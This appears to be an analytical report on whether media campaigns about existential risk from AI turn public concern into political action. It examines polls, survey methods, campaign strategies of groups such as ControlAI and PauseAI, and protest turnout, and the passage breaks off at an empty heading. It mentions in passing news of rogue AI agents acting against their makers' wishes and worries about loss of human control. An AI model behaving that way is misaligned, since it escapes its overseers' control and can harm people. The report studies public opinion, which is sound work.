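# Media work on existential risk from AI: does public awareness turn into action?

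## What is the strategy, and what must be true for it to work?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the wider term "existential risk" for extinction and any other way humanity could permanently lose its whole potential. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute of how AI could cause such a catastrophe, defines the term similarly. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. The argument is that companies are trying to build such a system without understanding it well enough to predict or control it, and that people could not stop a system that outthinks them and pursues its own aims.

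Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Others, including two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, rank the danger with nuclear war. A publicity strategy could fail even if the danger is real, so the size of the risk and the merits of the strategy are separate questions.

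Campaigners warn the public about existential risk from AI because slowing or stopping AI companies would take government action, and elected governments respond to voters. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, blames low public awareness for the failure of regulation such as SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024: "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" Campaigners rely on media work, the deliberate use of press, broadcast, film, books, online video and public events to change what people believe about a risk. They expect a worried public to press politicians, who will then act.

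### From elite institutions to mass audiences

For about a decade, most of the money went to work other than informing the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that rich donors from the technology industry used grants and nonprofits to persuade elite institutions that the risk was serious, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the people they supported found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. When the Existential Risk Observatory began in Amsterdam in May 2021 to reduce extinction risk by informing public debate, its founders knew of no other organisation that focused on the general public. They thought this was because researchers put research first, though they also noted fears that careless publicity might cause panic or make the subject partisan. Gabriel Alfour (2026), who designed the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI,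 is more critical. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, he accuses policy organisations of avoiding the word "extinction" to seem respectable and to stay within the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

The change came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* quotes the nonprofit's mission as "to reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The center hoped the sentence would open up discussion of AI's most severe risks, according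 to the accompanying announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

At about the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to the public with a TED talk and an article in TIME. Until then it had worked mainly on the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority. Its staff had lost confidence that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had gained some hope that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

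Two campaign groups also began in 2023. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants an international ban on superintelligence. PauseAI, a volunteer movement with groups in more than 15 countries, wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control.

By 2026 much of the effort had moved to online video. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on AI safety, had funded 30 content projects through a digital media accelerator. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, was researching public fears about AI and found that existential risk came last among the concerns it tested. The Philadelphia Inquirer also described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Other people's channels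 can reach far more viewers than a campaign's own. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one episode of the popular series SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. But these larger audiences may hear little about extinction. Some of the videos never mention the direst forecasts, and Hank Green, who hosted the sponsored episode, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

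### The chain from coverage to lower risk

Krugman (1965) recalled that in the years after the First World War, people assumed that "exposure equaled persuasion". By the time he wrote, researchers had come to think that the power of mass media was limited. They now divide the path from message to behaviour into stages. In a paper on a Stanford programme to prevent heart disease, Hochheimer describes a sequence of knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, in which mass media can shift the first two but a mixture of media and personal persuasion works best for changing behaviour. Campaigns on AI also need to change people's behaviour, and that behaviour then has to affect a government.

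| Link | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Items about the risk that reach an audience | Counts of articles, views or advertising impressions |
| Awareness | Connecting AI with human extinction without a prompt | Open survey questions |
| Concern | How worried people say they are when someone asks | Survey questions with fixed answers |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks against others when people say what matters most or decide how to vote | Questions that make people choose or rank |
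| Action | Behaviour with a cost, such as contacting a lawmaker, protesting, donating, volunteering or voting on the issue | Counts of messages, marchers, gifts and hours; studies of voting |
| Pressure | Politicians' sense that voters will reward or punish them on the issue | Interviews, contacts with their offices, public remarks |
| Policy outcome | A law, rule, budget or government decision | The official record |
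| Lower risk | A smaller chance of catastrophe | No direct measure; expert judgement |

Awareness has the strictest test. The Existential Risk Observatory surveys about 300 American adults, asking them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next hundred years. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware; "technology" is too vague to count. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in the latest round, though the Observatory calls its method rough and warns that some respondents do not take every question seriously. To measure the effect of a single article, it surveys about 50 readers. Barten reports that between 34% and 50% of readers newly connect AI with extinction, and that about half of this effect lasts. With samples this small, the margin of error for each article is about 13 or 14 percentage points either way.

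Concern and salience are easy to confuse, because polls measure both and both produce large headlines. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). These answers measure concern rather than salience, because respondents rated each goal on its own and could call all of them important. Many did. Protecting workers scored about as high as human control of AI, and majorities also wanted environmental protection and economic growth.

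But voters put other issues ahead of AI when they have to choose. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), published days before the election, reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped Gallup's list. Someone can sincerely want AI under human control and still vote based on living costs.

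Stated support, meaning agreement in a survey with a policy such as a pause or binding regulation, counts as concern rather than action because it requires no further effort from the respondent. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, most people already want AI slowed down, and lack of support is not the obstacle. If so, the obstacle is what researchers call the concern-action gap, the difference between how many people say they are worried and how many do anything about it.

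The final link depends on what a policy contains as well as whether one is passed. A government could respond to public alarm with a law on some other harm from AI, or with one so weak that companies carry on as before. ControlAI's leaders refuse to campaign against AI in general for this reason. They argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that a public with only a vague dislike of AI will get "weak, unfocused policies". PauseAI adds that one country acting alone would not be enough, because companies and states elsewhere would go on racing.

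### What a weak link does to the result

A short calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the numbers fall. Suppose a video reaches 1,000,000 Americans. Five per cent of them become newly concerned, and 1% of those write to a lawmaker:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 500 letters

The House of Representatives has 435 members, so if the writers are spread evenly across the country, each office receives about one letter. If half of the new concern fades before anyone writes, as happened to awareness in Barten's surveys, the total falls to 250 letters.

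Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and if any one is zero, the result is zero. But some rates can rise further than others. If the video made every viewer concerned and still only 1% of them wrote, lawmakers would receive 10,000 letters. The original video would produce the same number if 20% of its 50,000 concerned viewers wrote. So a campaign that keeps improving its films can still be limited by a rate that the films don't affect.

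Real campaigns are less mechanical than this. Five hundred letters from ten districts make fifty per office, which staff would be more likely to notice, and Miotti and colleagues propose concentrating on selected states. Viewers also talk to each other, and one of them may be a newspaper editor. Sudden events matter too. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes borrow from Mark and Paul Engler the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind", a surge of participation after a shock, which only an organised movement is ready to use. On that view, a low rate of action in quiet years is weak evidence of what the same supporters would do in a crisis, and the strategy is hard to test until a crisis comes.

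The full chain is much longer than three steps. ControlAI's leaders put their chance of winning an international ban at about 10% on a yearly budget of $50 million, a figure they admit comes mostly from gut feeling, and they name six conditions for success. Some concern the organisation, such as keeping a good internal culture while growing fast and continuing to raise money. Beyond the organisation, the issue must become one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries, and governments must act on the right understanding of the danger. The ban must also either include powers such as the United States and China or have a coalition behind it strong enough to deter those outside. If the six conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 68% chance of being met to give 10% overall. They are not fully independent, since an issue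 at the top of the news would also attract donors, but 68% is still a demanding average for a list that includes a worldwide ban.

Campaigners disagree about which step from awareness to action is weakest. Miotti and colleagues call basic awareness the main bottleneck, and Alfour leaves out persuasion, arguing that people who learn of a threat to their lives already care about it. Da Rui and Fournes think the problem comes later, in the lack of voters whom politicians can see and count. ControlAI's own figures give their view some support. Only about 2% of its supporters act on an email asking them to, even though they already know about the risk and chose to join its mailing list.

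### Three versions of the strategy

Campaigners do not all need the whole chain. Their plans differ mainly in whom they try to convince first.

Mass persuasion aims at the public at large, through advertising, popular books and creators' channels. Duleba argues in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. This version works only if every link in the chain holds for a great many people. It also requires repetition. ControlAI assumes, following a marketing rule of thumb, that an average person must see a message seven to ten times to remember it. If the strategy works, it puts pressure on many politicians at once, and they cannot easily dismiss that pressure as one faction's pet cause.

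A second approach is to inform the journalists, experts, creators and other public figures who pass ideas between the public and politicians. ControlAI argues that most people rely on trusted voices to tell them which complicated matters deserve attention. The Existential Risk Observatory has held debates that brought researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell together with members of parliament and journalists from TIME and The Economist. MIRI hopes to reach policy advisers, especially those with experience in national security, because some politicians lack the background to assess its claims. This approach may need only a few hundred people, but they have to find the argument convincing, repeat it without losing its main point, and have listeners who trust them. Green's sponsored episode reached listeners who trust him, but he may not have found the argument convincing.

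The third version starts with lawmakers and uses the public as support. ControlAI's plan, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies against superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a stand. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the most visible part of this work in Britain is private briefings that end with a request to publicly back binding regulation. ControlAI has given these briefings to more than 150 British parliamentarians. Voters take part through local chapters and an online tool for writing to their representatives. ControlAI (2026) describes the goal as "informed governments backed by public demand for action".

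This version can start without a large aware public, but it may soon need one. Da Rui and Fournes describe an imagined member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would use up her political capital and no constituent has ever written to her about it. They say they met a real case at their Brussels conference, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with them and asked for more public support. PauseAI UK accordingly states its purpose as turning "loose public concern into a focused political force".

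A reader who replied to Alfour's essay also objected that attention and information might be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but lawmakers would have to accept the underlying view of the danger to pass a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour answered that the distinction is easy to draw in hindsight, since the statements already exist and the laws do not.

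## How far have awareness and worry risen, and did media coverage cause it?

Far more Americans now think of AI when asked what could wipe out humanity than did at the end of 2022. But when pollsters name the danger, nearly half say they are concerned, about the same share in spring 2026 as three years earlier. Media coverage probably explains much of the rise in awareness, but a good deal of that coverage followed new AI products and accidents. The experiments on campaign material lack the comparison groups needed to show how much campaigners added.

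### Awareness without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has surveyed Americans five times with its open-ended question about the causes of human extinction. Participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The shares below are from the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), and the margins of error are based on its sample size of 300.

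| Round | Named AI | Margin of error | Change since previous round | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 | ±7.2 |

For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A change between two rounds has a wider margin because both rounds contain error. For the latest rise:

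1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) = 0.072, or 7.2 points

A rise of 10 points is more than sampling error would normally produce, and the true increase is probably between 3 and 17 points. The rise between April 2023 and April 2024 is well below its margin of error, so awareness may not have grown that year.

The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is rising faster than before. If the last two rounds were eight months apart, the average increase went from about 0.45 points a month to 1.25. But the margin of error on that difference is nearly one point a month, so the acceleration could be chance.

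These margins assume a random sample, which Prolific doesn't provide. People who do paid tasks online may notice AI earlier than others, and the mix of people on the site can change over three and a half years. The test is also generous, because it counts someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and then AI as aware, even if they think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. After the December 2025 round, Otto Barten was confident that awareness was rising, but he still thought it unlikely that a majority would back regulation aimed at extinction risk rather than job losses.

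### How the question changes the answer

In January 2023, a month after the Observatory's first round, Monmouth University polled 805 Americans by phone about AI as an existential threat. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects such surveys, 55% said they were worried. The Observatory's figure was 7%, and opinion can't have changed that much in a month. The Observatory's question measures what comes to mind, while Monmouth's measures whether people agree once someone else has raised the subject, which takes very little thought.

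Some poll respondents will agree to almost anything on a list. When YouGov offered nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. A similar share, 45%, were concerned in April when the question named AI (YouGov, 2026), so part of the worry about AI may be a general unease about technology.

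Polls from later in 2026 produced figures from 27% to 73%. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In mid-September, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for POLITICO and found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival.

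| Poll | Claim that respondents judged | Broad agreement | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2026 | AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned | 18% very concerned |
| Jain, May to June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | |
| Public First, September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | 17% almost certain |
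| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |

Agreement is highest for the loosest claim. People can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival without thinking it probable, while agreeing that something is "likely" means making a forecast. The answer options also affect the results, as Public First's 63% falls to 37% without the people who chose "moderate". Both September polls followed a run of news about AI agents acting against their makers' wishes, so some of the gap between spring and autumn may be a real change in opinion. Because the four polls asked different questions of different samples, they can't show how much of the gap comes from such a change and how much from the wording and answer options.

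Polls from campaign groups need extra care. Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Few people would expect good results from any powerful technology without proper safeguards, and significant harm covers much more than extinction.

Support for a pause varies just as widely. When Public First offered two choices, 48% said AI was already good enough and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, only 30% picked stopping work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% picked slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. In April 2023, 69% supported a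 six-month pause on some kinds of AI development when YouGov's question mentioned that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one.

PauseAI's claim that most people want AI slowed down is therefore well supported. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would also require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed the companies down. Support for a halt, which is what PauseAI demands, is much weaker, because many people who choose a pause over carrying on would settle for a milder option if the pollster offered one.

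### Has worry grown?

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about AI ending the human race, so its polls can show whether worry has grown. YouGov (2023) found 46% of 20,810 American adults very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% in November. The share fell to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. In April 2026 the share was 45%, close to its April 2023 level.

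More people answered "not sure" in 2026 than in 2023, but this doesn't seem to hide a rise in concern. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

Over nearly the same period, from April 2023 to December 2025, the Observatory's measure of unprompted awareness doubled. The samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that news about AI reminded people of a danger they would already have said worried them, and convinced few others. This still helps campaigners, because people have to think of a danger before they write to a lawmaker about it, but it helps less than one would think from the Observatory's figures alone.

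The 2024 dip also appears in general attitudes to AI. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. YouGov found an earlier shift, with the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rising from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% in April 2026. Concern about extinction may therefore follow the general mood, much of which has other causes. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that young adults worried about jobs. In YouGov's April poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 18% about the end of the human race.

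Some critics of extinction warnings cite a finding, which they attribute to the Seismic Foundation, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. In American polls, concern about extinction fell by only ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, and it later recovered. In April 2026, 80% of YouGov's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making.

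A change in the question alone could produce a fall of that size. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but when it asked people to choose whether humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own worried them more, only 33% chose the agents. Comparing the first type of question in one year with the second type in another would show concern halving even if nobody had changed their mind. Seismic's two figures are weak evidence of a decline unless they come from the same question in the same countries.

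### Experiments with articles, videos and a lecture

Trends don't show what caused them, so the Observatory also tested media items directly. In its pre-post studies, participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then answered the same questions again.

The Observatory's first study, in December 2022, involved 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. The material included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a short Vox article and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. On average, 40% of a group named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or moved it up their list, with results ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a somewhat larger effect than articles.

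In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. An Economist piece raised awareness in 52% of its group. CNN and CNBC interviews and a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI each raised it in 48%, and two Fox News items in about 30%. The Observatory added a measure of concern on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting down AI development, produced the largest rise in the estimated chance of extinction, at 11 percentage points. An article that Barten had co-written produced one of the smallest, at about 4 percentage points.

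The Observatory concluded that more trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME, against roughly 58% for Fox News. The idea is plausible, but the groups are too small to establish it. With 50 people in each group, the 22-point gap between The Economist and Fox News has a margin of error of about 19 points. It is also the widest of 21 possible comparisons, and chance alone would, on average, produce about one gap larger than its margin. The items also had different speakers and arguments. One Fox News item was a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while another item in the study featured a professor explaining why experiments must stop.

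The larger problem is the lack of a control group. People who answer a question about extinction, read an article about AI and extinction, and then answer the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. They may adjust their answers to match, a bias psychologists call a demand effect. Even participants who don't want to please the researchers will be thinking about AI because they have just read about it.

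The scoring adds to the bias. The Observatory counted everyone who moved AI up their list as a success and everyone who moved it down as showing no effect, so careless answers can raise the total but not lower it. Suppose ten people in a group of 50 answer at random, and five of them move AI up the second time while five move it down. The group scores 10% even if nobody has learned anything. The Observatory itself says that some participants don't take its questions seriously, so this may have affected its results.

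The April 2023 participants also said how likely they would be to vote for a moratorium on AI development. The Observatory later summarized its research as showing that people who are aware of the risk often support a government-mandated pause, and that some who are unaware do too. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust AI companies could be more likely both to think of extinction and to vote for a pause. The answers also measure stated support rather than action.

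A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 gave a similar result. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people before and after the event how probable it was that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

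Of the 89 audience members who completed both surveys, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The mean rose by about 6 points. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges, and the middle ranges were 20 points wide, so a median in the middle could only stay where it was or jump by 20 points.

The results for newcomers were stronger. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. If this pattern holds elsewhere, campaigners should have the most effect on people who haven't heard the argument before. Public lectures are a poor way to find them. Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the subject, and 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from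 AI should be a global priority. In a national poll of July 2023, which Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement.

About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out half of the audience. The two researchers were also the speaker and the moderator. They acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk on the danger may have felt pressure to report more danger, though the survey was anonymous. They did not question anyone again later.

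### How long persuasion lasts

A campaign needs its audience to stay convinced until they can act, such as when there is a vote or a bill. Neither of the Observatory's studies followed up with participants, and its estimate that about half of the effect persists comes from earlier research.

Studies of election campaigns handle these problems better because they compare randomly chosen groups and often question them again. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Contact made months before an election often seemed to persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it had faded by election day.

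Persuasion doesn't always fade. In an earlier experiment in Miami, Broockman and Kalla found that a single doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still there three months later. The canvassers had asked voters to talk about times when others had judged them for being different. Such a conversation is very different from showing someone a news clip, and much harder to repeat with millions of people.

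The result for elections may be too pessimistic for AI. Most voters know which party they prefer, but many have never considered whether AI could end humanity, so there is more room to change their minds. Still, the result shows why a survey taken minutes after a video is weak evidence of lasting change. A better test would randomly assign people to watch a video on AI risk or one on an unrelated subject, then question both groups weeks later in a survey that appears unconnected to the videos.

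### Campaigns, news and AI itself

The earliest rise in awareness owed more to ChatGPT than to campaigning. OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November 2022. By April 2023, the share of the Observatory's participants who named AI unprompted had risen from 6.9% to 12.3%, and at least 80% of every group had heard of ChatGPT. The Observatory thinks the surge in coverage of the chatbot may explain the change. Campaigners can claim some credit, since the open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023. But the Center for AI Safety had not yet published its statement on extinction, and most of the groups that now address the public were new or did not exist.

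Over the following year, unprompted awareness rose by only 3 points, even though the statement made headlines and several groups had just started work. YouGov's measure of concern fell from 46% to 43% between April and November 2023. In Britain, by contrast, where YouGov had tracked opinion for six years, YouGov (2023) found a 10-point jump in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. It mentioned both ChatGPT and the statement as background, but both were in the news that year, so we can't tell from the British figures which of them mattered.

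Timing also doesn't show what caused the rise to 24% by December 2025. In the 20 months before that round, much more capable AI systems came out and Soares and Yudkowsky published their book.

Barten guesses that the latest rise came from AI's faster progress, a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents, and the media attention they received. This is a personal impression that he has not tested, but it may be more credible because he is a campaigner himself and did not credit campaigners.

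A rough calculation points the same way. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a rise of 10 points means that about 27 million more people think of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Suppose that campaign videos work as well on ordinary viewers as they did on the Observatory's paid participants, with 40% newly aware and half of those still aware months later:

27,000,000 ÷ (0.40 × 0.5) = 135,000,000 viewers

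That is 75 times the audience of the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, and every viewer would have to be an American adult who had not heard the idea before. Campaigners' videos are unlikely to have reached that many new people within months, though national news coverage of a major incident could.

Using AI may also make people think about its future effects. In YouGov's survey of nine possible causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Frequent users could differ from other people in age or interests, so this doesn't prove that using AI causes the worry. But it suggests that part of the rise in awareness would have happened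 without any campaign, because more people started using AI.

The same events affected liberals and conservatives differently, however. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans saying the risks of AI are very serious. Conservatives may have been influenced by President Trump, who had been playing down the danger while the heads of leading AI companies were calling for development to slow down.

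An AI agent breaking into a computer system does not by itself suggest human extinction, and journalists often go to researchers and campaigners to make the connection. Campaigners may therefore have had more influence through other people's reporting than through their own videos. The surveys can't measure this influence, because none of them recorded where people got the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

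## Why does stated concern so seldom become action?

Very few of the people who worry about AI do anything about it. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% of Americans were very concerned that AI would end the human race. That would be nearly 50 million adults, yet PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people. Most worried people care more about other issues, and studies of earlier movements suggest that most supporters of any cause never seriously intend to act. But the gap between concern and action is much wider for AI than in those studies, even after many new recruits joined following a series of warnings in September 2026.

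### How AI ranked before the midterms

In AP-NORC's survey of 1,119 American adults on 8–12 October, 35% named AI as one of the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the Iran war, EconoTimes reported. That is a large share for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections. But the five figures add up to 337%, so people named more than three of these issues on average, and someone could list AI without it affecting their vote.

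"Artificial intelligence" also covers job losses, deepfakes and data centres, so the share who had extinction in mind must be lower than 35%. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

Far fewer people choose AI when they can name only one issue. On election day the Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About four in ten chose the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The remaining three in ten chose healthcare, immigration, the war, AI or something else. A month earlier, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been the top issue for four years and had just become more important than ever. Voters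 in both parties also wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran, according to the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026).

Low scores when people are asked to name the country's most important problem don't show indifference. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans this in July, in their own words, only 11% named the cost of living or inflation. That issue dominated the election, so almost any other will score very low.

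Voters also have to express many opinions with a single vote. In a Pew survey by Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 44% of voters saw their vote as a vote against President Trump. Someone in that group could be very worried about AI and still have no way to show it on a ballot.

By April 2026, congressional staff had noticed little demand for action on AI. Senior staff surveyed that month for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and living costs were on 93% of their lists, and AI or data centres were on 6%.

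Low salience is the best-supported explanation for inaction because the evidence for it is about AI directly, but it can explain only part of the gap between concern and action. If 1% of the Americans who put AI among their most important issues had joined a protest, more than 900,000 people would have protested.

### What people did in 2026

On 28 February, PauseAI UK, the campaign group Pull the Plug and others marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest so far focused specifically on AI. *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account on the website of the environmental group Extinction Rebellion, put the crowd in the thousands. The organisers' figure is more credible, since they would have wanted to report a bigger crowd if there had been one.

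Six months later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. News organisations around the world covered both statements, and the heads of several AI companies endorsed slowing down. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an October blog post, concluded that "nothing happened" and contrasted polls with the 300 marchers in London.

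That conclusion is wrong, and the London march can't support it because the march took place before the warnings. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that by 18 September tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Only two people took part in the group's first protest, in 2023. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI held a rally of around 1,000 people on 21 November, which the group described as its largest yet. The attendance figure comes from a single short news item, but if it is right, PauseAI's record crowd more than tripled in nine months.

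Most of the response took little effort. Signing up to a campaign takes a minute, and many people who sign up never do anything else. Street protest grew much less. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon resigned, about two dozen people rallied against the AI race outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Hundreds marched to Downing Street on 5 December, but Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, called for a protest about misinformation, surveillance, data centres and the environment, and did not mention extinction.

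Petitions did better than marches but still reached only a small share of worried people. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition asking Congress for binding safety laws, had 29,455 signatures by late October. Set against the Americans who were very concerned in April, that is:

48,600,000 ÷ 29,455 ≈ 1,650 very concerned people for each signature

Most of those people probably never saw the petition, and some may have signed another one. But Care2 says its own community has more than 45 million members, and fewer than one in 1,500 of them signed.

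Donations are also small. In early 2026 PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run, and its grant from PauseAI's global organisation was due to end mid-year. If 10,000 of the people who signed up in September each gave £10 a year, they would cover the budget.

Contacts with lawmakers are harder to count, because congressional offices don't publish how many messages they receive on each issue. PauseAI UK reports that several people who attended its Brussels conference later met their members of the European Parliament. These meetings took much more effort than a signature, but there were only a few.

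AI protests can draw small crowds even when they address a familiar, immediate concern for parents rather than extinction. In *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools*, Pak (2026) reports that about 50 people gathered outside Google's New York offices in November to oppose AI in schools, and that campaigners held similar rallies in several other cities that day.

### How supporters drop out

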